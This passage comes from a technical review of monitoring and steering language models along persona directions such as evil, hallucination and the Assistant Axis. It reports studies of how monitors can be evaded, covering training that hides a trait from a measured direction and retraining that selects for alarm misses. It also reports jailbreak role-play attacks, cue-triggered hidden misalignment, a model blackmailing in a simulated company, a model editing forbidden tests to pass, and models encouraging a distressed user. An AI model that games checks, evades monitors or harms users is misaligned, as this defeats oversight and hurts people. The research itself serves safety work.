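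There is some reason to expect the old direction to remain usable after a short fine-tuning run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Galichin and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features instead of creating new ones. Much longer training can change a direction more. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied evil directions during pretraining and used Baumeister's four roots of evil to classify the answers the directions produced. They found that the mix of motives in those answers changed under the same "evil" label, and that sadism grew at first, when the direction itself was changing most.

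Nghiem's results suggest that changing the training method can make the alarm threshold unreliable even when the directions still work. Training all the weights instead of a small added set moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.91 in the dangerous runs. The alarm still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. Drift built up over about 60 steps with the small added set but levelled off within 10 steps with full training, so the timing the predictor had learned no longer applied.

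An alarm calibrated on some models may not work on others. One calibrated on smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. On Phi-4, a model of the same size, the alarm calibrated on smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints.

Long harmless training causes the opposite error, false alarms, so movement in the activations alone is a poor reason to reject a long run. Nghiem and colleagues trained their models for 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and misaligned answers stayed below 6% throughout. An alarm based only on the distance moved along the main axis of drift still flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. When they added the number of steps and the average speed of the drift, and included a long harmless run in the calibration data, false alarms fell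 to 2.8% in one model and zero in the other three. *Objective Matters* (2026) likewise found that harmless maths training mostly had no detectable effect on a Llama model's answers about narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy, at least with small and medium amounts of data.

The alarm also fails if the starting model is already misaligned. The formula subtracts *h̄*₀, so any malice present at the start contributes nothing to the shift. In Nghiem's tests, the original alarm never went off in such runs. A recalibrated alarm flagged every checkpoint at thresholds of 15% or lower, and at 22% it missed about a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints. A developer who receives a model from someone else should test its behaviour before treating it as the baseline.

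The developer can check a direction's meaning directly by extracting it again from the fine-tuned model, comparing the new direction with the old one, and steering the fine-tuned model with the old one. This takes more work than reading a projection, but doing it once near the end of an important run seems reasonable.

### Training against the monitor

A developer might be tempted to make the model's score part of its training, for example by minimising

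*L* + *λ* · Δ*s*,

where *L* is the usual loss and *λ* sets the penalty for drifting towards evil. Training can lower Δ*s* by making the model less malicious. It can also move the same information to a direction the monitor doesn't measure. In the toy residual stream, suppose the evil direction is (2, 1). If training moves the trait to (−1, 2), which is at a right angle, and the later layers learn to respond to that instead, the model behaves just as badly with a shift of zero. Nothing in the penalty favours the honest solution, and which of the two is easier for a real model to learn is an empirical matter. Nghiem and colleagues leave deliberately hidden behaviour outside what their monitor can guarantee.

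The same problem can arise without any penalty in the loss, because retraining until the alarm stays silent selects for its failures. Suppose a developer has a dataset that makes models malicious, and the alarm detects 90% of the resulting runs. The developer retrains with a new random seed whenever the alarm goes off. If the misses are independent, the chance that a malicious model gets through within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

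Removing the suspicious data is safer than rerunning the training until the model passes the monitor. The developer can also keep a second monitor, built from different prompts and traits, and check it only after choosing the final model. If the developer then rejects that model and chooses another, the second monitor has become part of the selection too.

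## Preventative steering during training

A developer who has to fine-tune on suspect data can try to keep an unwanted trait out of the weights during training. Preventative steering, proposed in "Persona Vectors", adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) does this with the usual steering step, adding *α* times an evil direction at one layer. The loss function stays the same, so training doesn't reward the model for moving the trait somewhere a monitor doesn't measure.

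### Why the weights learn less of the trait

Suppose that the training data call for a shift of *t* units along the evil direction. The weights can learn a shift of *w*, and steering supplies a shift of *c*. Training then minimises

(*w* + *c* − *t*)².

The derivative is 2(*w* + *c* − *t*), which is zero when *w* = *t* − *c*. For a target of *t* = 4, training gives *w* = 4 without steering and *w* = 1 with *c* = 3. When the developer turns the steering off, a shift of 1 remains instead of 4. Steering also reduces the pressure on *w* from the first step, since the derivative at *w* = 0 is −8 without steering and −2 with it.

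The coefficient has to suit the data. If *c* is 5, the weights learn a shift of −1 to cancel the surplus. On clean data, where *t* = 0, a coefficient of 3 gives *w* = −3, so the model should end up further from evil than it started.

Real data also contain things that lie off the evil direction. Let the target be (4, 3), with steering only on the first axis. Training now minimises

(*w*₁ + 3 − 4)² + (*w*₂ − 3)²,

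and the answer is (1, 3). The model learns the second axis in full, which is what the developer wants if that axis stands for, say, the medical vocabulary in a set of bad medical advice.

The developer would not want this result if the first axis is harsh wording and the second is a wish to hurt people. The finished model would then have most of the ill will in the data but little of the rudeness that might have revealed it. An extracted direction will probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that malice lies along (0.8, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the steered axis. The target (4, 3) contains 5 units of malice, and the learned shift (1, 3) still contains 0.8×1 + 0.6×3 = 2.6 units. A monitor on the steered axis would show a 75% drop, from 4 to 1, although malice had fallen by only 48%.

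A quadratic with two variables is simpler than a neural network, whose later layers may react to a large push in ways that a linear argument doesn't predict. But researchers can check the toy case's predictions, and some have done so.

### New facts and clean data

Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who both worked on "Persona Vectors", published *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* in 2025. Their first experiment was about hallucination, which means stating made-up things as fact. They reasoned that a model has trouble telling a new true fact from an invented one, because both lie outside what it has learned. A model trained on new facts could therefore learn those facts, or it could become the kind of assistant that states things it is unsure of.

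In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each turned into 20 short conversations. The model's accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more. Preventative steering with a coefficient of 1.25 brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the hallucination direction from the finished model during generation also removed the extra hallucination, but at the strength required (2.0), accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Subtraction also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while preventative steering did not.

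The 14-point loss is small compared with the alternative, but it suggests that the hallucination direction overlaps with the model's tendency to say anything new at all. In the toy case, part of what the developer wanted the model to learn lay on the first axis.

In the second experiment, Chen and Arditi steered the model while training it on harmless data, either ordinary medical answers or answers the model had generated itself. Scores for flattery and hallucination started above zero and fell to about zero, which fits the prediction that steering on clean data pushes the model away from the trait. The evil score started close to zero and stayed there, so the experiment could not have detected a push away from evil. MMLU scores hardly changed. A company could apparently steer with the evil direction in every fine-tuning job without noticeably lowering its models' MMLU scores, although MMLU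 is a narrow test and could miss other changes.

### Changes in what the model refuses

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for such changes in refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that brought out flattery or hallucination and raised the steering coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. At each step they measured the trait, coherence, and scores on MMLU and three safety benchmarks. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests with a rubric, and the unsafe half of XSTest measures how often the model complies with unsafe prompts.

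Steering along the hallucination direction had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination:

| Model | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 0 | HarmBench attack success, coefficient 3 | Hallucination, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the change in safety had occurred by a coefficient of 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Scores on StrongREJECT fell along with those on HarmBench, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts did not fall as far, levelling off at roughly 25–30% in the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% in the larger one. In Llama, attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose again.

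The attack success rates before steering help to explain the pattern. On Llama, the rate was 61% after training on the hallucination data and only 8% after training on the flattery data. Learning to make things up seems to have weakened the model's refusals too, perhaps because answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer, is similar to answering every request. Tang and colleagues think that much of the steering's effect was to counteract this weakening.

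Flattery itself fell further in two of the three models, to 27.9% in Llama and 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results in every model. Attack success on Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench began and ended at 48%, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and unsafe compliance rose from 42% to 59%, so a developer who ran only one of these tests could have reported no effect, an improvement or a decline.

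MMLU scores never moved by more than 2.1 points within a sweep, so checking MMLU alone would have missed these effects. However, each data point comes from a single run, and the smaller differences may be noise. Tang and colleagues did not audit the evil trait. The Llama result for flattery is a reason not to assume that removing evil would strengthen refusals, even though the instructions at the kind end of the evil direction ask for safety and ethics.

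A coefficient of 1.25 removed the extra hallucination in Chen and Arditi's experiment but barely reduced it in Tang and colleagues', probably because of two differences. Chen and Arditi steered every layer, whereas Tang and colleagues steered only one. Tang and colleagues' data also produced very strong traits, with scores of 89–100% before steering. In the toy case's terms, their *c* was probably well below *t*.

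### Asking for the trait in the prompt

A developer can also use a written instruction to elicit the unwanted trait during training. Two groups proposed this at about the same time, in papers both named *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin every training example with a short instruction telling the model to show the trait. They leave the responses in the data unchanged and omit the instruction when they use the finished model.

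In the simplest example, GPT-4.1 trains on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and learns both habits. If "You always speak in Spanish" is added before each training example, the trained model answers in English but still often uses capitals. If the added instruction is about capitals instead, the model answers in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This nearly eliminated the broad misalignment caused by three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still wrote insecure code, so the prompt had not simply stopped them from learning. Tan and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the toy case: the prompt makes the bad behaviour unsurprising,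 so training changes the model's general character less.

The wording of the prompt matters more than this explanation suggests. Prompts containing "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, but "You are evil" was clearly weaker. In one test, subliminal learning raised how often a model named the owl as its favourite animal from 10% to 25%. A prompt about hating owls prevented this effect, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The model may be reacting partly to particular words rather than to the idea behind them.

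*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a way to choose a prompt. It measured how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the bad behaviour before training, and how well training with that prompt protected the model. The two measures had a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. We would expect this if the prompt acts as *c*, because a prompt that elicits the behaviour more strongly leaves less for the weights to learn.

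A fifth case doesn't fit this explanation. Prompts asking an untuned Qwen model for code that cheats on its tests produced no cheating before training, yet training with them still reduced the cheating the model learned. If the prompts caused no shift, they can't have worked by supplying part of the change that training aimed for. Training may instead have taught the model to cheat only when it sees such a prompt.

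In one experiment, they trained a model on replies to Reddit posts, selected for being both persuasive and toxic, and tested five versions of the training prompt. Four versions asked for a mean or harassing reply. These lowered the finished model's harassment score and slightly raised its persuasiveness, and the strongest wording worked best. The fifth version, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation filter, did not lower the harassment score. Inoculation can therefore make a model less rude while preserving the skill it learned from the same data. This is useful for building polite chatbots, but it may make rudeness a less reliable sign of malice.

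Inoculation takes almost no extra effort and needs no access to the activations, so a customer who can only upload training data can still use it. As with a persona direction, the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to name. Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection weakens as training continues. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with more harmful requests in general.

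### Penalties, removal and extra data

A developer can penalize any change from the original model, without specifying a trait. Kaczér and colleagues tried two such penalties. The first adds to the loss a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The second, called LDIFS, measures the distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.

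In the toy case, a penalty on all movement changes the problem to

(*w*₁ − 4)² + (*w*₂ − 3)² + *λ*(*w*₁² + *w*₂²),

which gives *w* = (4, 3) / (1 + *λ*). To leave the same evil shift of 1 as before, *λ* has to be 3, and the result is (1, 0.75). Steering left the second axis at 3. The penalty removes just as much evil but also removes three quarters of everything else.

Tan and colleagues group preventative steering with concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, as methods that change the activations during training. Ablation removes a direction from the activations, while steering adds more of it. In the toy case, blocking the first axis means that *w*₁ has no effect on the loss, so it stays at 0, and the developer doesn't have to find the right coefficient. But the mismatch of 4 between the model and its data remains, whereas steering with *c* = 4 would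 have removed it. If a real network can produce the same behaviour in some other way, the mismatch that ablation leaves can still push training towards it.

The last approach changes the data. Interleaving mixes ordinary harmless conversations into the training set. Kaczér and colleagues also developed a version that selects the conversations. For a question and answer *d*, the score is

*s* = (*L*_mis − *L*_aligned) / (*L*_aligned + *ε*),

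where *L*_aligned is the aligned model's prediction error on the answer, *L*_mis is the average error of several deliberately misaligned models, and *ε* stops very small errors from dominating. If the aligned model's error is 1.0 and the misaligned average is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. High-scoring answers are the ones a misaligned model would be least likely to give. Many of them turned out to be refusals, and training on those made the model incoherent on ordinary questions, so the researchers filtered them out.

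### The methods side by side

Kaczér and colleagues compared all of these except ablation, and they did use an evil direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with about 5,400 examples each. The table averages their results over the four datasets. The middle column shows how often the model gave bad answers in the subject it was fine-tuned on.

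| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training subject | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Evil direction, *α* = 5 | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
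| Interleaving, selected 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Adding the evil direction gave the fewest misaligned answers and left the model far more coherent than one without a defence. Each result comes from a single run, so the gap between 0.8% and 1.0% is not meaningful. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers for general alignment, not for malice.

Inoculation did much worse here than in Tan's experiments with GPT-4.1. Kaczér and colleagues report that it worked well in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its success may depend on how well the model understands the instruction.

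Whether the middle column should be high or low depends on the developer's aim. Kaczér and colleagues want a model to learn whatever its data contain, including bad advice, because they have in mind a company that sells fine-tuning and shouldn't interfere with what its customers train. A developer who fears that the data are malicious might want the bad advice to disappear too. The separate figures are more informative than the average. With the evil direction, the model wrote insecure code about as often as without it (51.3% against 51.6%), but bad legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%. Bad legal advice is evidently much closer to the evil direction than insecure code is. Emergent misalignment from the code data still fell from 4.0% to 0.1%, so the model learned to write insecure code with almost none of the broader misalignment, as expected from the toy case with two axes.

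The KL penalty showed the predicted weakness on an algebra task invented by Kaczér and colleagues, in which the symbols for plus, minus, times and divide swap meanings. The model got 30–38% of the harder versions right after ordinary fine-tuning, and about as many after training with steering along the evil direction. With the KL penalty it got 0–1%, no better than before training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalty did not lower the score, and steering raised it from 41.6% to 48.8%.

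Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.3% to 90.7% on school maths. With the evil direction added at a coefficient of 1, the model stayed at 66.0%, and at 5 it fell to 38.3%. The derivation assumed a fixed target, which is true when the training answers are already written. Here the steered model had to produce the answers itself, and steering it toward evil probably made them less likely to be correct. Training with an inoculation prompt reached 91.0%, and interleaving also avoided the problem.

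The methods differ little in how much compute they need. Building the evil direction took less than one GPU-hour, and the penalties and the inoculation prompt added very little. Interleaving adds training time in proportion to the extra data, and the selected version also needs several models to process every candidate conversation once. Kaczér and colleagues recommend selected interleaving as the best all-round choice, and their evidence supports this, provided that the model behaves as well in other situations as it does on their questions.

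### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a strong reason to doubt that it will. They tested defences that work on the standard questions by changing the questions to look more like the training data.

The first experiments mixed harmful and harmless training data. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%. In another test, a fifth of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model was harmless when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored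 on a fishing trip. Further training on harmless conversations reduced such effects without removing them.

Inoculated models had the same fault. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, GPT-4.1 looked safe with no system prompt but became misaligned when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same words had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, the training data contained answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format from the training data. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this answer when the system prompt was empty, but the rate was close to 100% when the inoculation prompt was used again. Telling the model *never*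 to adopt unexpected characters also made it answer as Hitler in many runs.

These models had still learned the bad character and tied it to a cue. This agrees with the result for the untuned Qwen model, which learned less cheating from prompts that had never made it cheat. It also means that the low rates for interleaving and inoculation in the table could be partly an artefact of the questions. The defences are still worth having because, as Dubiński and colleagues point out, they often lower the misalignment rate even when the cue is present. Repeating the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers when GPT-4.1 had learned from its own inoculated answers, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's.

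Preventative steering was not one of the three interventions they studied, and there are arguments both ways. It adds no telltale phrase to the training prompts that the model could attach the bad behaviour to. But the steering itself is a kind of cue. In the toy case, the weights learned a shift of 1 while steering supplied the other 3. A user who asks for a villain may also add 3, which brings the total to 4, the full shift needed to fit the bad data. The same request would bring the original model only to 3.

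A developer can test for this by steering both the finished model and the original with the coefficient used in training. If the finished model gives clearly worse answers, its weights have kept part of what the steering was meant to keep out. The developer could also check without changing the activations, by using prompts that call for a cruel character and prompts in the style of the fine-tuning data.

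## Monitoring and correcting a model in use

A developer can measure the projection of a deployed model's activations onto a persona direction as it generates text, and change the activations if the projection looks bad. The developer can apply this inference-time steering to some conversations and not others. Correction methods differ mostly in how they affect answers that were already fine.

### Subtraction, ablation and capping

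Let *u* be the evil direction shrunk to length 1. Subtraction takes away a fixed amount *c* whatever the activation is:

*h* ← *h* − *c u*.

Ablation removes the whole component. For a direction of length 1, the earlier formula becomes:

*h* ← *h* − (*h · u*) *u*.

Capping does nothing until the projection passes a limit *τ*, and then removes only the excess:

*h* ← *h* − max(*h · u* − *τ*, 0) *u*.

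In the toy residual stream with the evil direction (3, 4), *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 7. The table applies all three operations, with *c* = 3 and *τ* = 5, to this activation and to (2, 1), which might come from an ordinary answer.

| Operation | Result for (5, 5), projection 7 | Result for (2, 1), projection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (3.2, 2.6), projection 4 | (0.2, −1.4), projection −1 |
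| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 |
| Capping | (3.8, 3.4), projection 5 | (2, 1), projection 2 |

Subtraction changes the ordinary answer as much as the evil one. Ablation makes the two activations identical, so the later layers process them the same way. Capping does not change the ordinary answer, but it still allows evil up to the limit.

Ablation also sets the projection to zero, but harmless answers may typically have a different value. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes a variant called affine ablation that sets the projection to its average in harmless answers. If that average is 2, (5, 5) becomes (2, 1). *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the general form, called clamping, which sets the projection to any constant the developer chooses.

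The decision to intervene can also depend on a direction other than the one being corrected. *SteeringSafety* tests conditional steering, which applies the correction only when the activation's cosine similarity to a chosen "condition" vector is above a threshold. A developer could use this to suppress evil only in conversations that resemble a known attack.

### An axis built from 275 characters

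In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied capping to a direction that measures how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play, rather than how malicious the model is.

They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 characters, from gamers and oracles to a hive mind, answering 240 questions under five different instructions per character. That makes 1,200 answers for each one. A judge discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the average activation over the rest became the character's vector. The models also answered the same questions as themselves. The axis is

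*a* = *h̄*(assistant) − (1/*R*) Σ *r*ᵢ,

where *h̄*(assistant) is the average activation when the model answers as itself and *r*ᵢ is the vector for character *i*, out of *R* characters that the model played fully.

One could compute such a direction between any two groups of answers, so it matters that Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same direction without singling out the assistant. They looked for the direction along which the character vectors varied most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fanciful figures lay towards one end, and reviewers and consultants lay towards the other. The ordinary assistant lay almost at one end of this range, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions of variation.

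Part of the axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into a chatbot. When the researchers added the axis to base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the models described therapists and consultants more often and a religious calling less often.

The test of the axis on harmful requests used jailbreaks that told the model to play someone who would comply. These drew harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of request without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate significantly, mostly without outright refusals. For example, Llama suggested vandalism when it was told to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead.

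A low projection on this axis shows that the model has left its usual role, but not that it has become evil. In one experiment, Qwen played a character for one turn and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and only the demon was especially harmful. A developer therefore needs something else, perhaps an evil direction, to find out what kind of character the model has adopted.

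### Conversations that cause drift

A model can also leave the assistant role without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. The projection stayed in the assistant's normal range throughout the coding and writing conversations, but fell well below it when the user talked through emotional problems or questioned the model about its own awareness.

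In the messages that came before low projections, some users disclosed something painful, some demanded that the model describe its inner experience, and others asked for creative writing in a particular voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in its role.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous answer. An apparent gradual drift may therefore come largely from the user's messages becoming more intense. This also means that a model can recover. After a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, several requests for ordinary explanations moved it back towards the assistant persona, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

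The reassuring result for coding may not hold in long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps. Compressing the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably reset them, but a single reminder of the intended role largely did. A reminder is much simpler than editing activations, and it also works when the developer can't access them.

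### What capping did

For the Assistant Axis the cap is a minimum, because the danger lies in a projection that is too low. The rule Lu and colleagues used is

*h* ← *h* − min(*h · u* − *τ*, 0) *u*,

with *u* now pointing towards the assistant. Above *τ* nothing happens, and below it the activation moves back up to *τ*. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, in the later half of each network. They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the projections in their character data.

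This cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The starting rates were 65% to 88%, so perhaps a quarter to a third of the answers were still harmful. The models' scores barely changed on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing many combinations on these same measures, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new jailbreaks.

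The cap probably acts more often than the toy case suggests. The 25th percentile was close to the *average* for ordinary assistant answers, so a fair number of those answers must fall below it and get a small push. The cap may harm fiction more, since requests for a distinctive voice are among those that move the model away from the assistant. None of the four tests measures how well a model writes a story.

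Some harmful responses came in conversations that nobody intended as attacks. In one, a simulated user in emotional distress became attached to Llama and eventually spoke of wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama encouraged the idea. In another, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people, and Qwen gave more measured answers. A real user would have replied differently to different answers, so the replays only test how the models respond to fixed messages.

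### The axis in other languages

A direction extracted in English may not be the right one for a user writing in Swahili. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translated instructions and questions. Two separate extractions in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969, while the similarity between the English axis and those for other languages ranged from 0.378 (Swahili) to 0.911 (Spanish). Similarity tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web, though Chinese was an exception, at only 0.62 despite being common online.

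They then gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, with a jailbreak that tells it to play an amoral character called AIM. A judge counted how often the model gave clear and useful help. Averaged over the nine languages, the rate was 0.511 without steering and 0.229 with the strongest push towards the assistant. A push in the other direction raised it to 0.577. Results differed greatly between languages. In Chinese, the unsteered model never gave an answer with the top harmfulness score, so steering had nothing to reduce.

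Using an axis from the user's own language instead of English made surprisingly little difference. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, the axis from the user's language produced a harmful-assistance rate 2.1 percentage points higher than the English axis did. When they steered towards the assistant, it did slightly better than the English axis at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one. For additive steering, an English axis therefore seems to be an adequate substitute.

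Capping is more sensitive to language because it depends on where the limit is as well as on the direction. With a limit calibrated on English, the model's ordinary state lay above the limit only in English. It lay below the limit in the other 30 languages, and furthest below in those with the least web text. An English cap would therefore change the model's activations during ordinary answers in every other language. Yoo and colleagues measured this from the activations and didn't generate capped answers, so the effect on quality is unknown. No native speakers checked the translations or the judge.

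Evil directions may have a similar asymmetry. Yoo and colleagues cite Kim and Kang's finding that evil vectors transfer better from languages with plenty of data to languages with little than the reverse. This is convenient for developers whose extraction prompts are in English.

### Suppressing a trait and erasing it

A steered model that stops giving evil answers may still represent evil internally, because subtracting the persona direction shifts every activation by the same amount. For example, the projections of the activations (5, 5) and (2, 1) onto that direction are still 5 apart, so a monitor with a lower threshold separates them as well as before.

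Shrinking the component doesn't erase it either. The conceptor method that Razdan and Balamurugan studied uses a soft filter, which reduces activations along the directions in which answers with the trait vary most, but never to zero. If the filter shrinks a component from 3 to 0.3, a new readout can multiply it by 10 to recover the 3. They show algebraically that this works for any linear readout of the filtered activations.

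They confirmed it by training new probes on the edited activations. These probes are linear classifiers that learn to tell answers written under a trait's instructions from answers written under the opposing instructions. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each kind of answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over three models and seven traits, including evil.

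| Edit to the activations | Balanced accuracy of fresh probes |
|---|---|
| None | .893 |
| Soft filter | .893 |
| One random direction removed | .893 |
| LEACE, one direction removed | .663 |
| INLP, 20 directions removed | .669 |

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) seeks the smallest edit that prevents a linear classifier from detecting the concept better than guessing on the data used to fit LEACE. INLP trains a classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. Removing a single well-chosen direction eliminated about 60% of the probes' advantage over guessing.

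The remaining .663 is well above chance. The eraser learned from 120 answers and was tested on different questions, so it may have had too little data to find the right direction exactly. Even a score of .5 would only mean that *linear* classifiers had failed, and a model's later layers are not linear. Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text after erasure, so their results don't show whether an erased model behaves better.

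A monitor has to read the activations before the correction. Ablation sets the projection onto the persona direction to zero at every token, whatever the model was about to write, so a monitor that reads the activations afterward will detect nothing. If the developer also corrects earlier layers, they need to recalibrate the monitor's threshold with that correction running.

### Desperation and blackmail

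A monitor for the evil direction can also work as designed and miss serious harm, because other directions can lead to harm too. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors in a simulated company where the model had an opportunity for blackmail. Increasing "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. Because the researchers changed both emotions together, the 50-point rise can't be attributed to desperation alone.

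Blackmail is instrumental harm, so an agent that gives no weight to spite will still do it if the stakes are high enough, and desperation makes the stakes look high. The instructions used to extract the evil direction call for hatred, cruelty and pleasure in pain, none of which a desperate blackmailer needs. The evil projection might still rise while the model writes the threat, since threats are menacing text, but the warning would come late because the model would already be carrying out the blackmail.

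The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that such vectors are emotions in any useful sense, and think Claude has learned to represent the *concepts* of emotions instead. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, speeds up some decisions and lasts for a while, and the same emotion looks different in the brain from one occasion to the next. The steering result holds either way, but monitoring would be less reliable if Goldenberg and Gross are right. A concept of desperation should also become active when a desperate user writes in, so the projection alone wouldn't show whether the desperation was the user's or the model's.

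A direction built partly from hateful wording has little to detect in conversations like Llama's with the distressed user. The model was affectionate throughout and told the user that they had a special relationship. Such answers could still do more harm than an insult. The Assistant Axis did register this conversation, because the model's projection onto it fell as the conversation went on.

### Failure and cheating

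In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tracked a related state through long coding tasks. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday jobs, such as tuning a piano or restoring a chair, in which things went well or badly. The stories couldn't name emotions or state how the job was going, and none involved cheating. The difference between the averages for the two kinds of story is a direction they call "task badness".

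Qwen3.6-27B then worked on a programming task whose tests contradicted each other. The honest response was to report that the task was impossible, but the model often edited the tests, which its instructions forbade. In the ten turns before an edit, the projection rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of a typical activation. In runs without cheating, the projection rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the cheating, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on tasks the model could solve.

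No fixed threshold on the projection would have separated cheating runs from honest ones, because 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. The rise within a run was more informative, so a monitor of this kind has to compare the projection with its values on earlier turns of the same run. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the projection was high in all failing runs, honest or not, and did not predict cheating.

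Steering directly affected cheating. The table shows the results of steering Qwen away from each direction on a task where it cheated 97% of the time without steering. Each steering vector was a quarter as long as a typical activation.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia, as an unrelated emotion | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
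| Task badness | 39% |

Steering with a random vector did not change the rate. At this strength, the model still recognised that the tests were contradictory and kept trying honest fixes for longer. The steering was about ten times as large as the natural rise before cheating, so ordinary variation in this state probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

### Side effects that benchmarks hide

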